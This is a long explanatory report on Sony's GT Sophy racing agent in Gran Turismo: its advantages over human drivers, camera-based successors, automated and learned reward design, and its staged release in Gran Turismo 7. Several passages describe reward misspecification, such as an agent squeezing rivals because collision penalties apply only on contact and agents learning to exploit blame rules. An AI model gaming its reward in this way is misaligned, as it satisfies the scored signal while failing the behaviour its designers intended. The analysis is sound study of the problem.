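Jones was more ambivalent in Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022), calling the experience impressive but saying it had made her feel a little powerless. GT Sophy's racing lines were so difficult that she could perhaps manage them once but would never try them in a race. That is a problem because Sony wanted GT Sophy to be an enjoyable opponent, and players can't learn much from a line that only a machine can repeat.

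### Was it a fair contest?

Wurman and colleagues wanted a reasonably fair contest, using methods that could also work inside the finished game. Each side still had some advantages. GT Sophy received exact figures for the load and slip of every tyre, which a driver has to guess from the car's behaviour. It couldn't brake harder than a human, because the same physics applied to both. Humans had the advantage of traction control, which experts often use at a standing start.

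Humans also had smoother controls. Competitive players use steering wheels and pedals that the game reads 60 times a second, whereas GT Sophy sends ten commands a second. A person can turn a wheel smoothly without making 60 separate decisions a second. In a plot of one corner at Sarthe, Fraga's steering and braking follow gentle curves, while GT Sophy's inputs change in steps.

GT Sophy also reacted several times faster than a human. Its solo speed didn't depend on this, since agents retrained with artificial delays were still superhuman at Maggiore. But on an empty track, an agent can learn to compensate for a constant delay by acting a little earlier.

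GT Sophy reacts faster than a human when the car ahead brakes without warning. Its delay is up to 30 milliseconds, compared with a human's 250. Suppose it follows a rival at 70 metres a second, and both cars slow equally hard to 30 metres a second for a corner. If GT Sophy starts to brake only when it detects that the rival has braked, the gap shrinks by 40 metres for every second of delay. That is up to 1.2 metres with GT Sophy's delay and 10 metres with a human's.

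GT Sophy's delay could be longer than 30 milliseconds, since it observed the game only ten times a second. If the rival braked just after one observation, GT Sophy would take up to about 130 milliseconds to react, and the gap would shrink by 5.2 metres. That is still about half the distance the gap would shrink for a human who reacts in 250 milliseconds. Good drivers also know roughly where a rival will brake and leave a margin, but GT Sophy could leave a smaller one, stay deeper in the slipstream and still avoid the rear-end collisions that stewards punish.

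GT Sophy's quick reactions may therefore have helped both its results and its etiquette. A race between humans and a version of GT Sophy with a 200-millisecond delay, scored with the stewards' penalties, would show how much, but Wurman and colleagues report no such race.

### What three races can show

The October result comes from three races against four drivers from one country, each race with a different combination of car and track. Peter Wurman told Scientific American that the team had trained a separate version of GT Sophy for each combination, so the event didn't show that one agent could drive any car anywhere. Gran Turismo's website lists three more exhibition races against top drivers in 2022, in Salzburg and Monaco. Two used other tracks, and one had the drivers in rally cars, but the website doesn't give the finishing order.

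J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who wrote a commentary on the paper in *Nature*, told Scientific American that Gran Turismo reproduces many of the differences between real cars and tracks. He said he knew of no other published work that came as close to showing AI racing humans on equal terms.

Gerdes was mainly interested in how self-driving cars plan their movements. Engineers usually let neural networks recognise and predict what is around the car, then calculate its path from the laws of physics. GT Sophy's network chose the path as well, even at the limit of the tyres' grip. Gerdes saw this as a reason to reconsider which parts of the problem need physics. He also thought that finding a fast route among unpredictable humans might hold lessons for machines that work beside people, such as surgical robots.

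He told NPR that nobody could take the paper and try it on a self-driving car the next day (Valentine, 2022). Steven Shladover, who researches automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in Scientific American, noting that real roads have cyclists, pedestrians, animals, bad weather and objects that fall off lorries, none of which appear in the game.

Shladover's objection matters less for racing etiquette than for road safety, because a race track has no cyclists either. A more important gap for etiquette is that GT Sophy didn't race ordinary players in either event. The four champions were skilled, polite and racing in front of the game's makers, while ordinary players brake in odd places, forget to look sideways and sometimes ram people for fun.

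### Agents that drive from camera images

GT Sophy's exact knowledge of the track and the other cars was the advantage least like a human driver's, and Sony's researchers later built agents without it. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* describes an agent that drives Gran Turismo 7 using a forward camera view, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the car's own speed, acceleration and steering. Only the critic received the map of the track, and only during training.

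The agent drove solo laps at Monza, on a Tokyo expressway track and at Spa, under the same conditions as earlier online events that each had more than 130,000 human players. The researchers recorded 500 laps on each track, 100 from each of five training runs. The agent beat the fastest human in 94 per cent of laps at Monza, 99.8 per cent at Tokyo and all of them at Spa. Its best laps were comparable with those of a GT Sophy agent that the team had retrained for the newer game.

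Precise track data therefore didn't account for GT Sophy's superhuman lap times. In one chicane at Monza, the camera agent gained 0.24 seconds on the fastest human by driving closer to the track limits, losing only 16.5 per cent as much speed as the human did. Because it relied on images, the agent performed much worse when the researchers changed the time of day and with it the light.

The 2025 agent by Lee and colleagues raced other cars, using a similar camera view without the mirror and a memory that let it keep track of cars it could no longer see. A version without the memory couldn't overtake anyone. In each test, the agent started last behind 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI and raced four laps at Tokyo, Spa or Sarthe.

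Lee and colleagues compared the agent with two people and a version of GT Sophy. One was Mikail Hizal, a champion at Gran Turismo's world events in 2019 and 2020. The other was a Sony employee with more than 25 years' experience of the series, who usually ranks in the top 3 to 5 per cent in online time trials. They mainly measured the winning margin, the distance between the agent and its nearest rival at the finish. They also recorded how long each car spent touching others.

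| Track | Winning margin of the camera agent | Time in contact with other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Larger than GT Sophy's, the expert's and the champion's | No clear difference reported |
| Spa | About the same as GT Sophy's, larger than both humans' | No clear difference reported |
| Sarthe | Larger than the expert's and than most of the champion's | Longer than the champion's and GT Sophy's |

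Lee and colleagues think the camera agent did better than GT Sophy at Tokyo because it could see which way other cars were pointing. GT Sophy treats a rival as a moving point, which is a handicap on a narrow track with walls close on both sides.

Sony AI later overstated this result when it wrote that the camera agent had outperformed "the original GT Sophy" at Tokyo. The GT Sophy in this experiment was a new agent, not the one that won in October 2021. It had practised only against the built-in AI, which suited this test because all the opponents were built-in AI, but it hadn't trained against the mixture of opponents that prepared the 2021 version for human champions.

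The contact times at Sarthe resemble the problem of 2021. Most of the collisions happened around the first corner, and Lee and colleagues suggest that GT Sophy avoided more of them than the camera agent did because it had the exact positions of the other cars. They attribute the camera agent's longer contact time to randomness in the game, since small early differences can put the cars in very different places.

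How they chose the agent probably contributed too. From each training run, they took the saved policy with the largest winning margin, as long as its contact time was lower than the champion's worst. A policy could pass this test and still touch other cars more than the champion did in a typical race. The human figures also come from only three attempts per track, compared with 500 races for each chosen policy, and the humans could restart an attempt if they spun.

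Contact time doesn't show who caused a collision, and no steward or test driver judged the camera agent. The agent also hasn't raced top human drivers, who exposed GT Sophy's weaknesses in July 2021. Lee and colleagues leave those races to future work.

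## Designing the reward without hand-tuning

Engineers tuned the weights of GT Sophy's 2021 reward function by hand, and each new set needed a week or more of training before people could race against the resulting agent. GamesBeat's *The breakthrough AI racing agent GT Sophy debuts for Gran Turismo 7* reports Peter Wurman's estimate that designing the training took a couple of years, while the training itself took about two weeks on 20 PlayStation 5 consoles.

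Weights are hard to choose even for a much simpler problem. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a study in which 11 reinforcement learning specialists chose eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a marked pad. They could see how many points their weights gave to recorded landings, but they couldn't train an agent to check. Five had no other help. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final choices hit the pad in 20 per cent of attempts, compared with 100 per cent for the task's standard reward function. The other six also saw a score for how often their weights ranked pairs of landings as an expert had. Their agents reached 63 per cent, after an average of 44 adjustments. The groups are too small to measure the gain precisely.

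### The case against trial and error

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. One of the researchers, Peter Stone, also worked on GT Sophy. Eight of the teams they contacted explained how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the numbers and repeated the process.

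One objection to hand-tuning is that a reward function is supposed to state the task, so engineers who adjust it until one learning algorithm does well are changing the task to suit the algorithm. Another is that the tuned values may suit only the algorithm, training time and situations the engineers tested. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the test agents, and they knew of no research on the consequences.

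They accept tuning when watching an agent changes the designers' minds about what they want. The GT Sophy team's return to penalising every contact is arguably an example, because Polyphony Digital's drivers had rejected its agents and shown that the earlier reward function described the wrong behaviour.

Knox and colleagues also propose eight checks on a reward function. One is to take two drives that people would easily rank and calculate which earns more points. For road cars, they compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave more points to the crash. The other two gave more points to the parked car, but would still have favoured driving at crash rates far above the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

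Road standards don't suit a racing game, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge for one racing agent in their sample. For GT Sophy, a steward could rank two ways of taking a corner alongside a rival: leaving room, or squeezing the rival until it brakes. Squeezing earns more points, because the collision penalties apply only if the cars touch. Tuning the weights can't correct this, because none of the reward's eight components measures the room left for a rival.

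Another check is whether the reward uses shaping, meaning points for behaviour that should lead to a good result rather than for the result itself. The result of a race is the finishing order and any penalties, and GT Sophy's reward function includes neither. An agent can learn to collect shaping points even when doing so worsens the result. GT Sophy's habit of passing too early on a straight may be a mild example.

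Some forms of shaping provably can't change which way of driving is best. A well-known one gives every situation a score and adds γΦ′ − Φ to the reward at each step, where Φ is the score before the step and Φ′ the score after it. In the discounted sum of rewards, the intermediate scores cancel, and the extra points that remain depend only on where the agent started.

The passing bonus comes close to this form. If Φ is GT Sophy's lead over a rival in metres, negative when it is behind, the bonus is Φ′ − Φ, which equals

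(γΦ′ − Φ) + (1 − γ)Φ′

The first part of the bonus is harmless. The second gives GT Sophy about 0.01 points per step for every metre it is ahead of a rival and subtracts the same for every metre it is behind, as long as the rival stays in range. The bonus therefore changes the agent's goal as well as helping it learn. Wurman and colleagues had a reason for this, since they wanted an agent that defends its position.

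Abandoning reinforcement learning wouldn't avoid these problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that designers pay too little attention to this stage, and notes that the same limitations apply to the hand-written objectives in conventional self-driving software.

### From one sentence to a reward function

In 2025, Sony researchers, including Wurman and Stone, tried to automate reward design. The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* starts from a typed goal. The main experiment used a deliberately vague one, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

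The program puts the goal into a longer prompt that lists the data available from the game, with a name, a type and a comment for each variable. The prompt includes no rulebook and no code for the game's physics. Apart from the game designers' definition of leaving the track, any knowledge of racing in the response to the first prompt has to come from the training of the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

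GPT-4o first describes a set of reward components in English, then writes them as Python code with a weight for each. The program runs the code on random inputs and sends back any errors for correction. Each round produces ten reward functions.

Training ten agents would be expensive, so a filter keeps five. It checks each reward function against comparisons of agents from earlier rounds. If there are n comparisons and the reward function agrees with P of them, its score is

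(2P − n) / n

This is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The filter probably did little in practice. The researchers found that it needed about 100 comparisons to be clearly better than guessing, and each search collected only 10 a round.

Each of the five remaining reward functions is used to train an agent for 300 epochs (an epoch is 6,000 training updates). GT Sophy's usual 1,500 epochs take about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4s, so a 300-epoch run should take about two days.

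A second model, GPT-4.1, then compares the agents in pairs. It receives video and game data from the first lap, or from the first three minutes if the lap takes longer, in 15-second clips. It describes what both agents do in each clip, and a language model reads the descriptions and must pick the better agent. A standard statistical method then ranks the five agents from the ten pairwise comparisons.

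A researcher steps in only at this stage, watching the top agent and writing comments. The comments go into the next prompt, along with the agent's reward code and a record of the points each component earned during training. GPT-4o can then change a weight or add, remove or rewrite a component. After four rounds, the researchers train the final reward function from scratch for the full 1,500 epochs.

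One search therefore trains 20 agents for 300 epochs each, which takes as many epochs as four full runs. This is still trial and error, though a program runs most of the trials. The system also chooses among reward functions after 300 epochs, while the final agent trains for 1,500, which is the mismatch that Knox and colleagues warned about.

### How the new agents raced

The researchers ran ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two reduced versions. One reduced version still received human comments but produced only one reward function per round, so it had nothing to compare. The other replaced the comments with a description written by a language model. All the agents drove a Mercedes-AMG GT3 for four laps at Lago Maggiore, starting last behind 19 cars driven by the built-in AI. The researchers compared them with a newly trained GT Sophy and a human with over 25 years'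 experience of the series.

| | Full system | One reward function per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the contact and off-course limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Searches that beat GT Sophy's average finishing place | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's average distance from the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

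The full system beat GT Sophy in some searches, but not in most. The difference between three successes and one could easily be due to chance. The human comments had a much clearer effect on clean driving. If they made no difference, all seven failures would fall in the group without comments only about once in 650 times.

The researchers set lenient limits by training five GT Sophy agents and using the longest contact time and the longest off-course time among them. Agents over the limits counted as finishing last.

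The evaluation covered 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance. The statistics could therefore leave out the worst races of an agent that usually drives cleanly but wrecks its own race and a rival's one time in ten. The opponents were all built-in cars, which are a weak test of close racing.

### What the language model wrote

The researchers classified the components of the 200 reward functions that the full system trained on. Every function rewarded progress and penalized collisions and leaving the track. Rewards for passing were also common, so the system had arrived at the same broad categories as GT Sophy's designers. However, GPT-4o may have trained on descriptions of the reward function that Wurman and colleagues published in 2022, which weakens the evidence that the system rediscovered these categories.

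A less common component, found in 59 per cent of the reward functions, gave the agent points for overtaking without a collision. This addresses a weakness in GT Sophy's passing bonus, which lacks this condition, although squeezing a rival without contact would still count as clean. Another 3.5 per cent penalised overtaking off the track. However, 55 per cent rewarded staying near the centre line, which is a poor way to race. Knox and colleagues describe an earlier racing agent that took slow lines partly because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

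Much of the difference between the reward functions came from their weights. By retuning the weights, the researchers could make almost any of the generated functions agree closely with the best one. They then retrained agents with retuned weights for two of the poor searches. One improved, while the other finished higher but collided more, even though its rewards now matched the best function's almost perfectly on the test recordings. Small differences between reward functions can evidently matter a good deal once an agent has trained for days.

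The researchers also asked for two new behaviours, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, both while otherwise obeying the rules. They judged the results by eye, and one search was enough for each. GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026) describes how players might instruct their own AI drivers this way, but notes that each round takes days and that this is research, not an announced feature.

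### Who decides what sportsmanship means

The instruction requires good sportsmanship but doesn't define it, so the system's standard had to come from the models, the researcher's comments and the limits based on GT Sophy. Those limits retain some of the earlier hand-tuning, since experts and game designers had refined GT Sophy's reward over years.

To test the automatic comparisons, the researchers asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo 7 to judge pairs of agents without knowing which reward had produced them. Two people agreed with each other on 78.5 per cent of pairs. The models' choices matched people's nearly as often, on 74.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the models had only video, as the people did, their choices matched on only 63 per cent, so the models relied heavily on the game's data.

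This shows that the models can usually pick the better racer. It is weaker evidence about etiquette, because these agents were only partly trained and some probably drove far better than others. People and models could agree that an agent that still spins off the track is worse, yet disagree about every close pass. A fairer test of etiquette would use pairs of equally fast agents that treat rivals differently, preferably with stewards as the human judges.

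The new method asks people for an easier judgment. Few people can say how many metres of progress to deduct for a sideswipe, but many can watch two races and say which driver behaved better. The automatic judge evaluates agents only after training, as did the committee that chose the 2021 version. Agents therefore have less chance to learn to exploit its verdicts, whereas earlier agents trained directly against the blame rules. That protection would weaken if the researchers ran many more rounds, as they suggest doing to collect enough comparisons for the filter.

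So good manners are now defined by the judgement of whoever compares the agents and comments on them, rather than by weights the engineers set. Seven of the ten searches without human comments broke the limits, which suggests that GPT-4o's judgement of sportsmanship wasn't enough on its own.

### Choosing how close to drive

Other Sony research leaves part of that choice until after training. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gran Turismo 7 agent trained to keep a set distance from other cars, up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. The network receives these distances as inputs, and they change from one practice race to the next, so a user can set them for the finished agent without retraining it.

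At each step, the agent receives a penalty that grows with how far it falls short of the set distance. With a sideways margin of half a metre, for example, an agent 30 centimetres from a rival's door is 20 centimetres short. Unlike GT Sophy's collision penalties, this penalty applies before any contact. The calculation treats cars as four-sided shapes rather than points.

The team tested the agent in five-car races at the Le Mans track with 50 different cars. With smaller sideways margins, it won more often from both the front and the back of the grid, but it also collided more. When it started at the front, it won more by blocking. With larger margins, it had fewer collisions and fewer wins, and it backed away when a rival approached. A designer can therefore set how rough or timid the agent is, but cleaner driving still means fewer wins.

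Keeping a margin around the car is also only part of leaving room. If GT Sophy drifts towards the edge of the track and the rival keeps moving away, the gap between them can stay at half a metre until the rival is on the grass.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used such an agent to produce driving for a further experiment, which learned reward weights from comparisons. The researchers took 79 recorded races and ranked them in 118 pairs from aggressive to timid, using signs such as collisions, trips off the track and overtaking attempts. A program then looked for the weights that best reproduced the ranking, by minimising

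1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the two races' total rewards under the given weights, y is 1 if the first race is preferred and −1 if the second is, and α sets how sharply the formula responds. The tanh function levels off for large differences, so a few labels that contradict the rest have little influence. For comparison, the default weights were 0.5 for both overtaking and collisions.

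| Style | Learned overtaking weight | Learned collision weight | Result against the default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 | More collisions and trips off the track, no clear gain in finishing place |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions and overtaking attempts, worse finishing place |

The aggressive agents' extra contact didn't help them, at least against 19 built-in cars at Sarthe. The researchers attribute this to spins and time lost off the track.

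*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* proves that, in the limit of very large α, the formula gives the same best weights with noisy labels as with clean ones, provided each label is more likely right than wrong. When people disagree about an overtake, though, the minority may not be mistaken. The agent would then learn the majority's manners, and the researchers leave reconciling several experts to future work. Learning weights also can't add a missing reward component, such as one for the room left to a rival.

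### Rules and recordings instead of rewards

*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) instead builds sportsmanship rules into a planner, a program that chooses a car's goals and path. Explicit rules are easier to inspect than weights, but someone still has to write them, and the GT Sophy team had already found that rules about blame could go wrong.

An agent could also learn from people's driving. Weaver, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BeTAIL*, trained a network on recordings of expert players in Gran Turismo Sport, including about 1.6 hours of laps at Maggiore. The first stage learns to predict the player's next steering and pedal inputs from the last few moments of driving. In the second stage, another network makes small corrections and earns

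−log(1 − D)

where D is the probability, as estimated by a third network, that a human produced the driving. The reward is about 0.7 when the third network can't tell and 2.3 when it is 90 per cent sure of a human. Nobody has to write down what good driving is.

But the inputs cover only the agent's own car and the track ahead, so the agent can learn a human's racing line and braking habits but not how people drive when another car is alongside.

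If the recordings included rivals, the reward would favour whatever was common among the recorded players, so shoving would earn points if they often shoved each other aside. Someone would still have to choose whose races to copy. Contact between careful drivers is also rare, so the recordings would contain few examples of the moments that matter most, much as the team in 2021 had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier.

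## GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7: where players can race it and where they cannot

Polyphony Digital has put four versions of GT Sophy into Gran Turismo 7 since February 2023 and has announced another for 10 December 2026. Owners of the game could race the first three at no extra cost, but the fourth is available only in a paid add-on. The table lists what Sony announced for each release, and "not given" means the announcement left out that detail.

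| Release | Date and update | Where players race it | Tracks and cars | Opponents and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race Together | 21 February to end of March 2023, update 1.29 | A temporary event | 4 tracks, fixed choice of cars | Four GT Sophy cars at three levels, or one in an equal car |
| GT Sophy 2.0 | 2 November 2023, update 1.40 (Spec II) | Quick Race | 9 tracks, more than 340 cars | Not given |
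| GT Sophy 2.1 | 27 March 2025, update 1.57 | Custom Race | 19 tracks, and players choose and tune GT Sophy's cars | Not given |
| GT Sophy 3.0 | 4 December 2025, update 1.65 (Spec III) | Power Pack, a paid add-on | 50 races in 20 categories | Not given |
| "Next evolution" | Due 10 December 2026 (Spec IV Part 2) | Not given | Not given | A new Power Pack level for advanced players |

Sony announced Race Together, GT Sophy 2.0 and the Power Pack for the PlayStation 5 only, although Gran Turismo 7 also runs on the PlayStation 4. Sony didn't mention the console when it announced version 2.1, but the restriction presumably still applied.

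### The 2023 trial

Race Together opened at 06:00 GMT on 21 February 2023. Players needed to be at least Collector Level 6, a rank that rises as they acquire cars. According to Gran Turismo's website, each of the four races had beginner, intermediate and expert settings. Strong players could also race a single GT Sophy in an identical car and compare their times with those of friends and a "Top 10 Stars" list.

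Ordinary players could keep up with GT Sophy, which had beaten champions, because they had better cars. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023) reports that the human always had a performance advantage except in the one-against-one mode.

Giving the player a faster car makes the race easier without making GT Sophy a worse driver. If the player's car is 10 km/h faster on a straight, it takes about seven seconds to go from 10 metres behind GT Sophy to 10 metres ahead, or 400 metres at 200 km/h. GT Sophy can then use its better cornering to attack. The alternative was to train an agent to drive more slowly or make mistakes, which might have included collisions with the player. Sony AI doesn't explain what else changed between the three settings.

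Icons above the GT Sophy cars showed emotions in response to events on the track. The 2021 policy only steered, accelerated and braked, so a separate part of the game probably chose the icons.

### From a temporary event to a standard opponent

After the trial, players could not race GT Sophy again for seven months. Sony AI (2023) announced GT Sophy 2.0 on 1 November, and both Sony and GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec II Revealed* (2023) list the release time as 06:00 UTC the next day. Players could then choose GT Sophy as an opponent in Quick Race, the mode previously called Arcade.

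The 340 cars covered 95 per cent of the models in the game, which leaves about 18 that players couldn't use against GT Sophy. Sony AI doesn't name them. The game automatically picked GT Sophy's cars to suit the player's car, so players had little control over the race. Sony's announcement lists no difficulty levels, but one player in the forum thread for *Gran Turismo 7 Spec II Revealed* mentions a "hard" mode.

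On 30 January 2025, Update 1.55 added Interlagos in Brazil and Mount Panorama in Australia to the tracks where players can race GT Sophy (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.55 details revealed, live today*). Two months later, Sony AI (2025) gave the total as 19 track options, which may count different layouts of the same circuit separately.

GT Sophy 2.1 brought the agent to Custom Race, where players set up their own events. They could choose the number of laps and GT Sophy's cars, fit upgraded parts, adjust the tuning, and set how quickly GT Sophy's tyres wore and how much fuel it used. The 2021 races left out tyre wear and fuel use, so failed attempts to pass had less serious consequences. With tyre wear switched on, a driver who brakes too hard in a failed attempt has less grip for the rest of the run.

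Fuel consumption also raises a problem that the 2021 training method couldn't solve. In a long race, a driver must decide when to stop for fuel, and the benefit may come many minutes later. With the 2021 discount factor, a reward one lap of Sarthe away is weighted at about two billionths of its full value. GT Sophy therefore needs either a separate program to plan its stops or a different kind of training. Sony hasn't published which it uses.

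### The paid version

The Spec III update of 4 December 2025 was free, but GT Sophy 3.0 was not. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4* describes it as exclusive to the Power Pack, which cost $29.99. Buyers also had to finish Menu Book 9, one of the sets of tasks that guide players through the game.

GT Sophy drives in all 50 of the Power Pack's races. They follow the format of a real event, with practice, qualifying and the race itself, and some last 24 hours. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4* (2025), published in November, gave the update number as 1.64, which a December post corrected to 1.65.

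Sony advertises version 3.0 as the most realistic and intense AI opponent in the series so far, but offers no comparison with version 2.1, such as lap times, finishing places or contact with other cars. The 24-hour format would be a harder test than a sprint because a policy that acts ten times a second would make 864,000 decisions, so even a rare fault is likely to show up.

### Announced for December 2026

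Gran Turismo's *Announcing Free 'Spec IV' Major Update* (2026) divides the update into two parts. It lists no GT Sophy changes for Part 1, which PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7’s Spec IV (Part 1) launches today* (2026) announced on 14 October. The December part includes "the next evolution of Gran Turismo Sophy" and a new Power Pack difficulty level for advanced players.

Part 2 is confirmed for release on Thursday 10 December 2026, according to Harrison-Lord (2026) in *Gran Turismo 7’s next Spec IV update includes seven cars*, on the racing-game news site Traxion. It was still unreleased on 4 December, when Harrison-Lord (2026) reported on its cars in *Six new Gran Turismo 7 cars confirmed, including Gr.3 Prelude*. Sony arranged a public demo in Tokyo from 4 to 6 December, which McGregor (2026) describes in *Gran Turismo 7’s Spec IV Part 2 update will be playable* without mentioning GT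 Sophy.

Sony hasn't explained what will be new about the agent. It lists the new GT Sophy separately from the new Power Pack level, which suggests they are different features. But Sony didn't specify in its September announcement whether the new agent will replace version 2.1 in the free modes, version 3.0 in the Power Pack, or both. The update is free, but it's unclear whether owners who haven't bought the Power Pack will get a better opponent.

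### The campaign, online races and rain

No release announcement mentions GT Sophy racing in World Circuits, the races that make up most of the single-player campaign. Spec III added seven World Circuits events, and PlayStation Blog doesn't mention GT Sophy for any of them. A player working through the campaign therefore mostly races the built-in AI, while GT Sophy appears in modes that the player has to choose or buy.

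Players had reported a partial way round this. In the forum thread for GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III Lands This December*, one poster wrote that Custom Race could recreate almost any campaign race with GT Sophy as the opponent, provided GT Sophy supported the track and the weather was not bad. Others wondered whether the agent could drive in the wet. Sony's announcement of version 2.1 promised that GT Sophy could drive in "any condition" players specified, but that sentence was about tyre wear and fuel, not weather.

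Sony's announcements don't include GT Sophy in online races between players either. Spec IV Part 2 will add two online features, races with randomly selected cars and drifting trials, and Sony lists GT Sophy separately from these. Sony hasn't given a reason for leaving it out, but one may be that a fast agent could take places and rewards from the people competing.

### The reasons Sony gives

Sony AI's most specific explanation for the limits is that the network has to fit on the PlayStation 5 and run in real time as part of the game. The research version ran on a separate computer, so it didn't have this restriction. The companies play-tested many ways of releasing GT Sophy before settling on Race Together.

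Sony AI also deliberately limited the 2023 trial to four cars on four tracks. It says this let it check how well the network performed inside the game and work out what engineering and game design a full release would need. It also wanted players' reactions before going further. These reasons don't explain why GT Sophy 3.0 appears only in the Power Pack or why the campaign still lacks the agent.

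The size of the network was probably not the main obstacle. The 2021 racing policy had four layers of 2,048 units, or roughly 14 million weights including those for the inputs. Driving 19 cars at ten decisions a second would take about 2.7 billion multiplications a second and as many additions. The PlayStation 5's graphics chip can do about ten trillion such operations a second, so the network would use less than a thousandth of the chip's capacity. At four bytes a weight, it would need about 56 megabytes of memory.

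However, the console also has to run the game's physics and draw a new frame many times a second, so the network's calculations must fit into the time left in each frame. Sony hasn't published the size of the shipped network, so this estimate is based on the research version. It still suggests that the console's processing power alone doesn't explain why GT Sophy drives on some tracks and not others.

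### Why the list of tracks grew slowly

Training time is a more likely explanation for the limits on tracks, though Sony doesn't give it in the release announcements. In 2021, the team trained a separate policy for each combination of car and track, and each run took a week or more. Pairing 340 cars with nine tracks would have taken 3,060 runs. The team could do at most nearly 50 runs at a time in 2021, so at that rate the training would have taken at least 61 weeks, but GT Sophy 2.0 came out 36 weeks after the trial began.

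One network must therefore have learned to drive many cars, unless Sony had far more consoles than before. Sony's later research makes this plausible, since the agent that keeps a set distance from rivals raced 50 different cars at the Le Mans track. Version 2.1 also let players change parts and tuning, which created too many possible cars to train a separate network for each.

Sony added tracks for GT Sophy by name and in small groups. It may have done so because each track needed its own training, or because a single network could drive every track but the team had to check each one before release. A general network might work well on most circuits and still misjudge one chicane. As in 2021, people would have to watch it race to catch squeezing and blocking.

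Rain would add to the work because a policy trained only on dry roads would brake too late in the wet. If a car can slow by 20 metres per second each second in the dry and 15 in the wet, slowing from 70 to 30 metres per second takes 100 metres in the dry and about 133 in the wet. A policy that kept its dry braking point would reach the corner too fast or run into a rival who had braked earlier. It would need to practise on wet roads, ideally with varying amounts of water, which would multiply the training time on every track.

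The campaign may be harder to change because Polyphony Digital set up its events for slower built-in cars. Replacing those cars would change how difficult each race is and how quickly players earn money and unlock cars. This is also an inference, but it fits with Sony introducing GT Sophy through optional modes.

### What changed between the research and shipped versions

The research version of GT Sophy was meant to win, and it did in October 2021. Sony AI says the next challenge was to make the agent enjoyable for players of all levels without losing the game's realism. Before Race Together, Sony AI was already training the agent to imitate human racing behaviour more closely for a November 2022 exhibition race, which ran on a PlayStation 5 in Gran Turismo 7.

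Yamauchi, the head of Polyphony Digital, said in February 2023 that the aim was an opponent that players could enjoy racing and learn from. This is harder to measure than winning, because a beginner may enjoy a close defeat more than an easy win, and an expert may want the opposite. In its announcement of version 2.1, Sony AI says it trained GT Sophy to show more "sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament", but it gives no measure of these qualities.

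Making the agent suitable for ordinary players probably changed what it needed to learn about contact. The 2021 agent trained against earlier agents and the built-in AI. Less skilled players may brake too early, turn across another car or hit it from behind. If Sony had added such drivers to the training and kept the same penalty for any contact, GT Sophy would have received more penalties for other drivers' mistakes and might have become timid again. Without them, the agent would have encountered those mistakes only after release. Sony hasn't published which opponents it used to train any shipped version.

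There is no evidence that GT Sophy learns from the people it races. Sony AI said in 2023 that it would use players' social media comments in its future work, so any improvements based on them come through the developers and later updates. Yamauchi said in the version 2.0 announcement that GT Sophy "continues to evolve daily", but he was describing Polyphony Digital's work with Sony AI. Training the research version also took far more hardware and time than a player's console could provide during a race.

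Sony doesn't say whether it uses driving data from players' races to train GT Sophy. If it did use this data, the developers would have to choose which races to include, because online races involve a good deal of deliberate ramming.

### What Sony has not published about the shipped reward

Sony has not published the reward function of any shipped version, so outsiders don't know which components it uses or how it weights them, including how large the penalty for a collision is compared with the reward for passing. They also don't know whether the beginner, expert and "hard" settings use different rewards, different networks or only different cars.

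The closest published description of the shipped reward is the GT Sophy baseline in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, which includes a fault-based collision penalty. The researchers used this baseline to train agents for Gran Turismo 7, so the shipped reward may be similar. But the paper leaves out the weights, and Polyphony Digital may not have chosen the reward that works best in experiments.

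Sony also hasn't published figures on how often the versions of GT Sophy in the game hit other cars, or had independent stewards publicly review their races. The detailed evidence on GT Sophy's etiquette, including the ablations and the stewards' penalties, comes from the research version, which no player can race.

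## How players received it

The public evidence about the racing etiquette of the released versions comes from people who raced against them, mostly in posts on the forums of GTPlanet, a fan site for the series. Forum posters are not representative of all players. People tend to post when something has delighted or annoyed them, and regulars are faster drivers than most players. In Theufcveteran's thread *Your Experiences With GT Sophy*, one poster wrote that in the 2023 trial, most people on the forum passed the leading GT Sophy car within a lap. The thread has 177 comments, while Gran Turismo 7 had more than two million monthly users in December 2025, according to a figure from Yamauchi in Libertad Digital's *Gran Turismo 7 no deja de crecer y seguirá recibiendo actualizaciones* (2026).

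Press reviewers usually wrote after a few hours' play, and one raced GT Sophy at Sony's own event.

### Was it more fun than the built-in AI?

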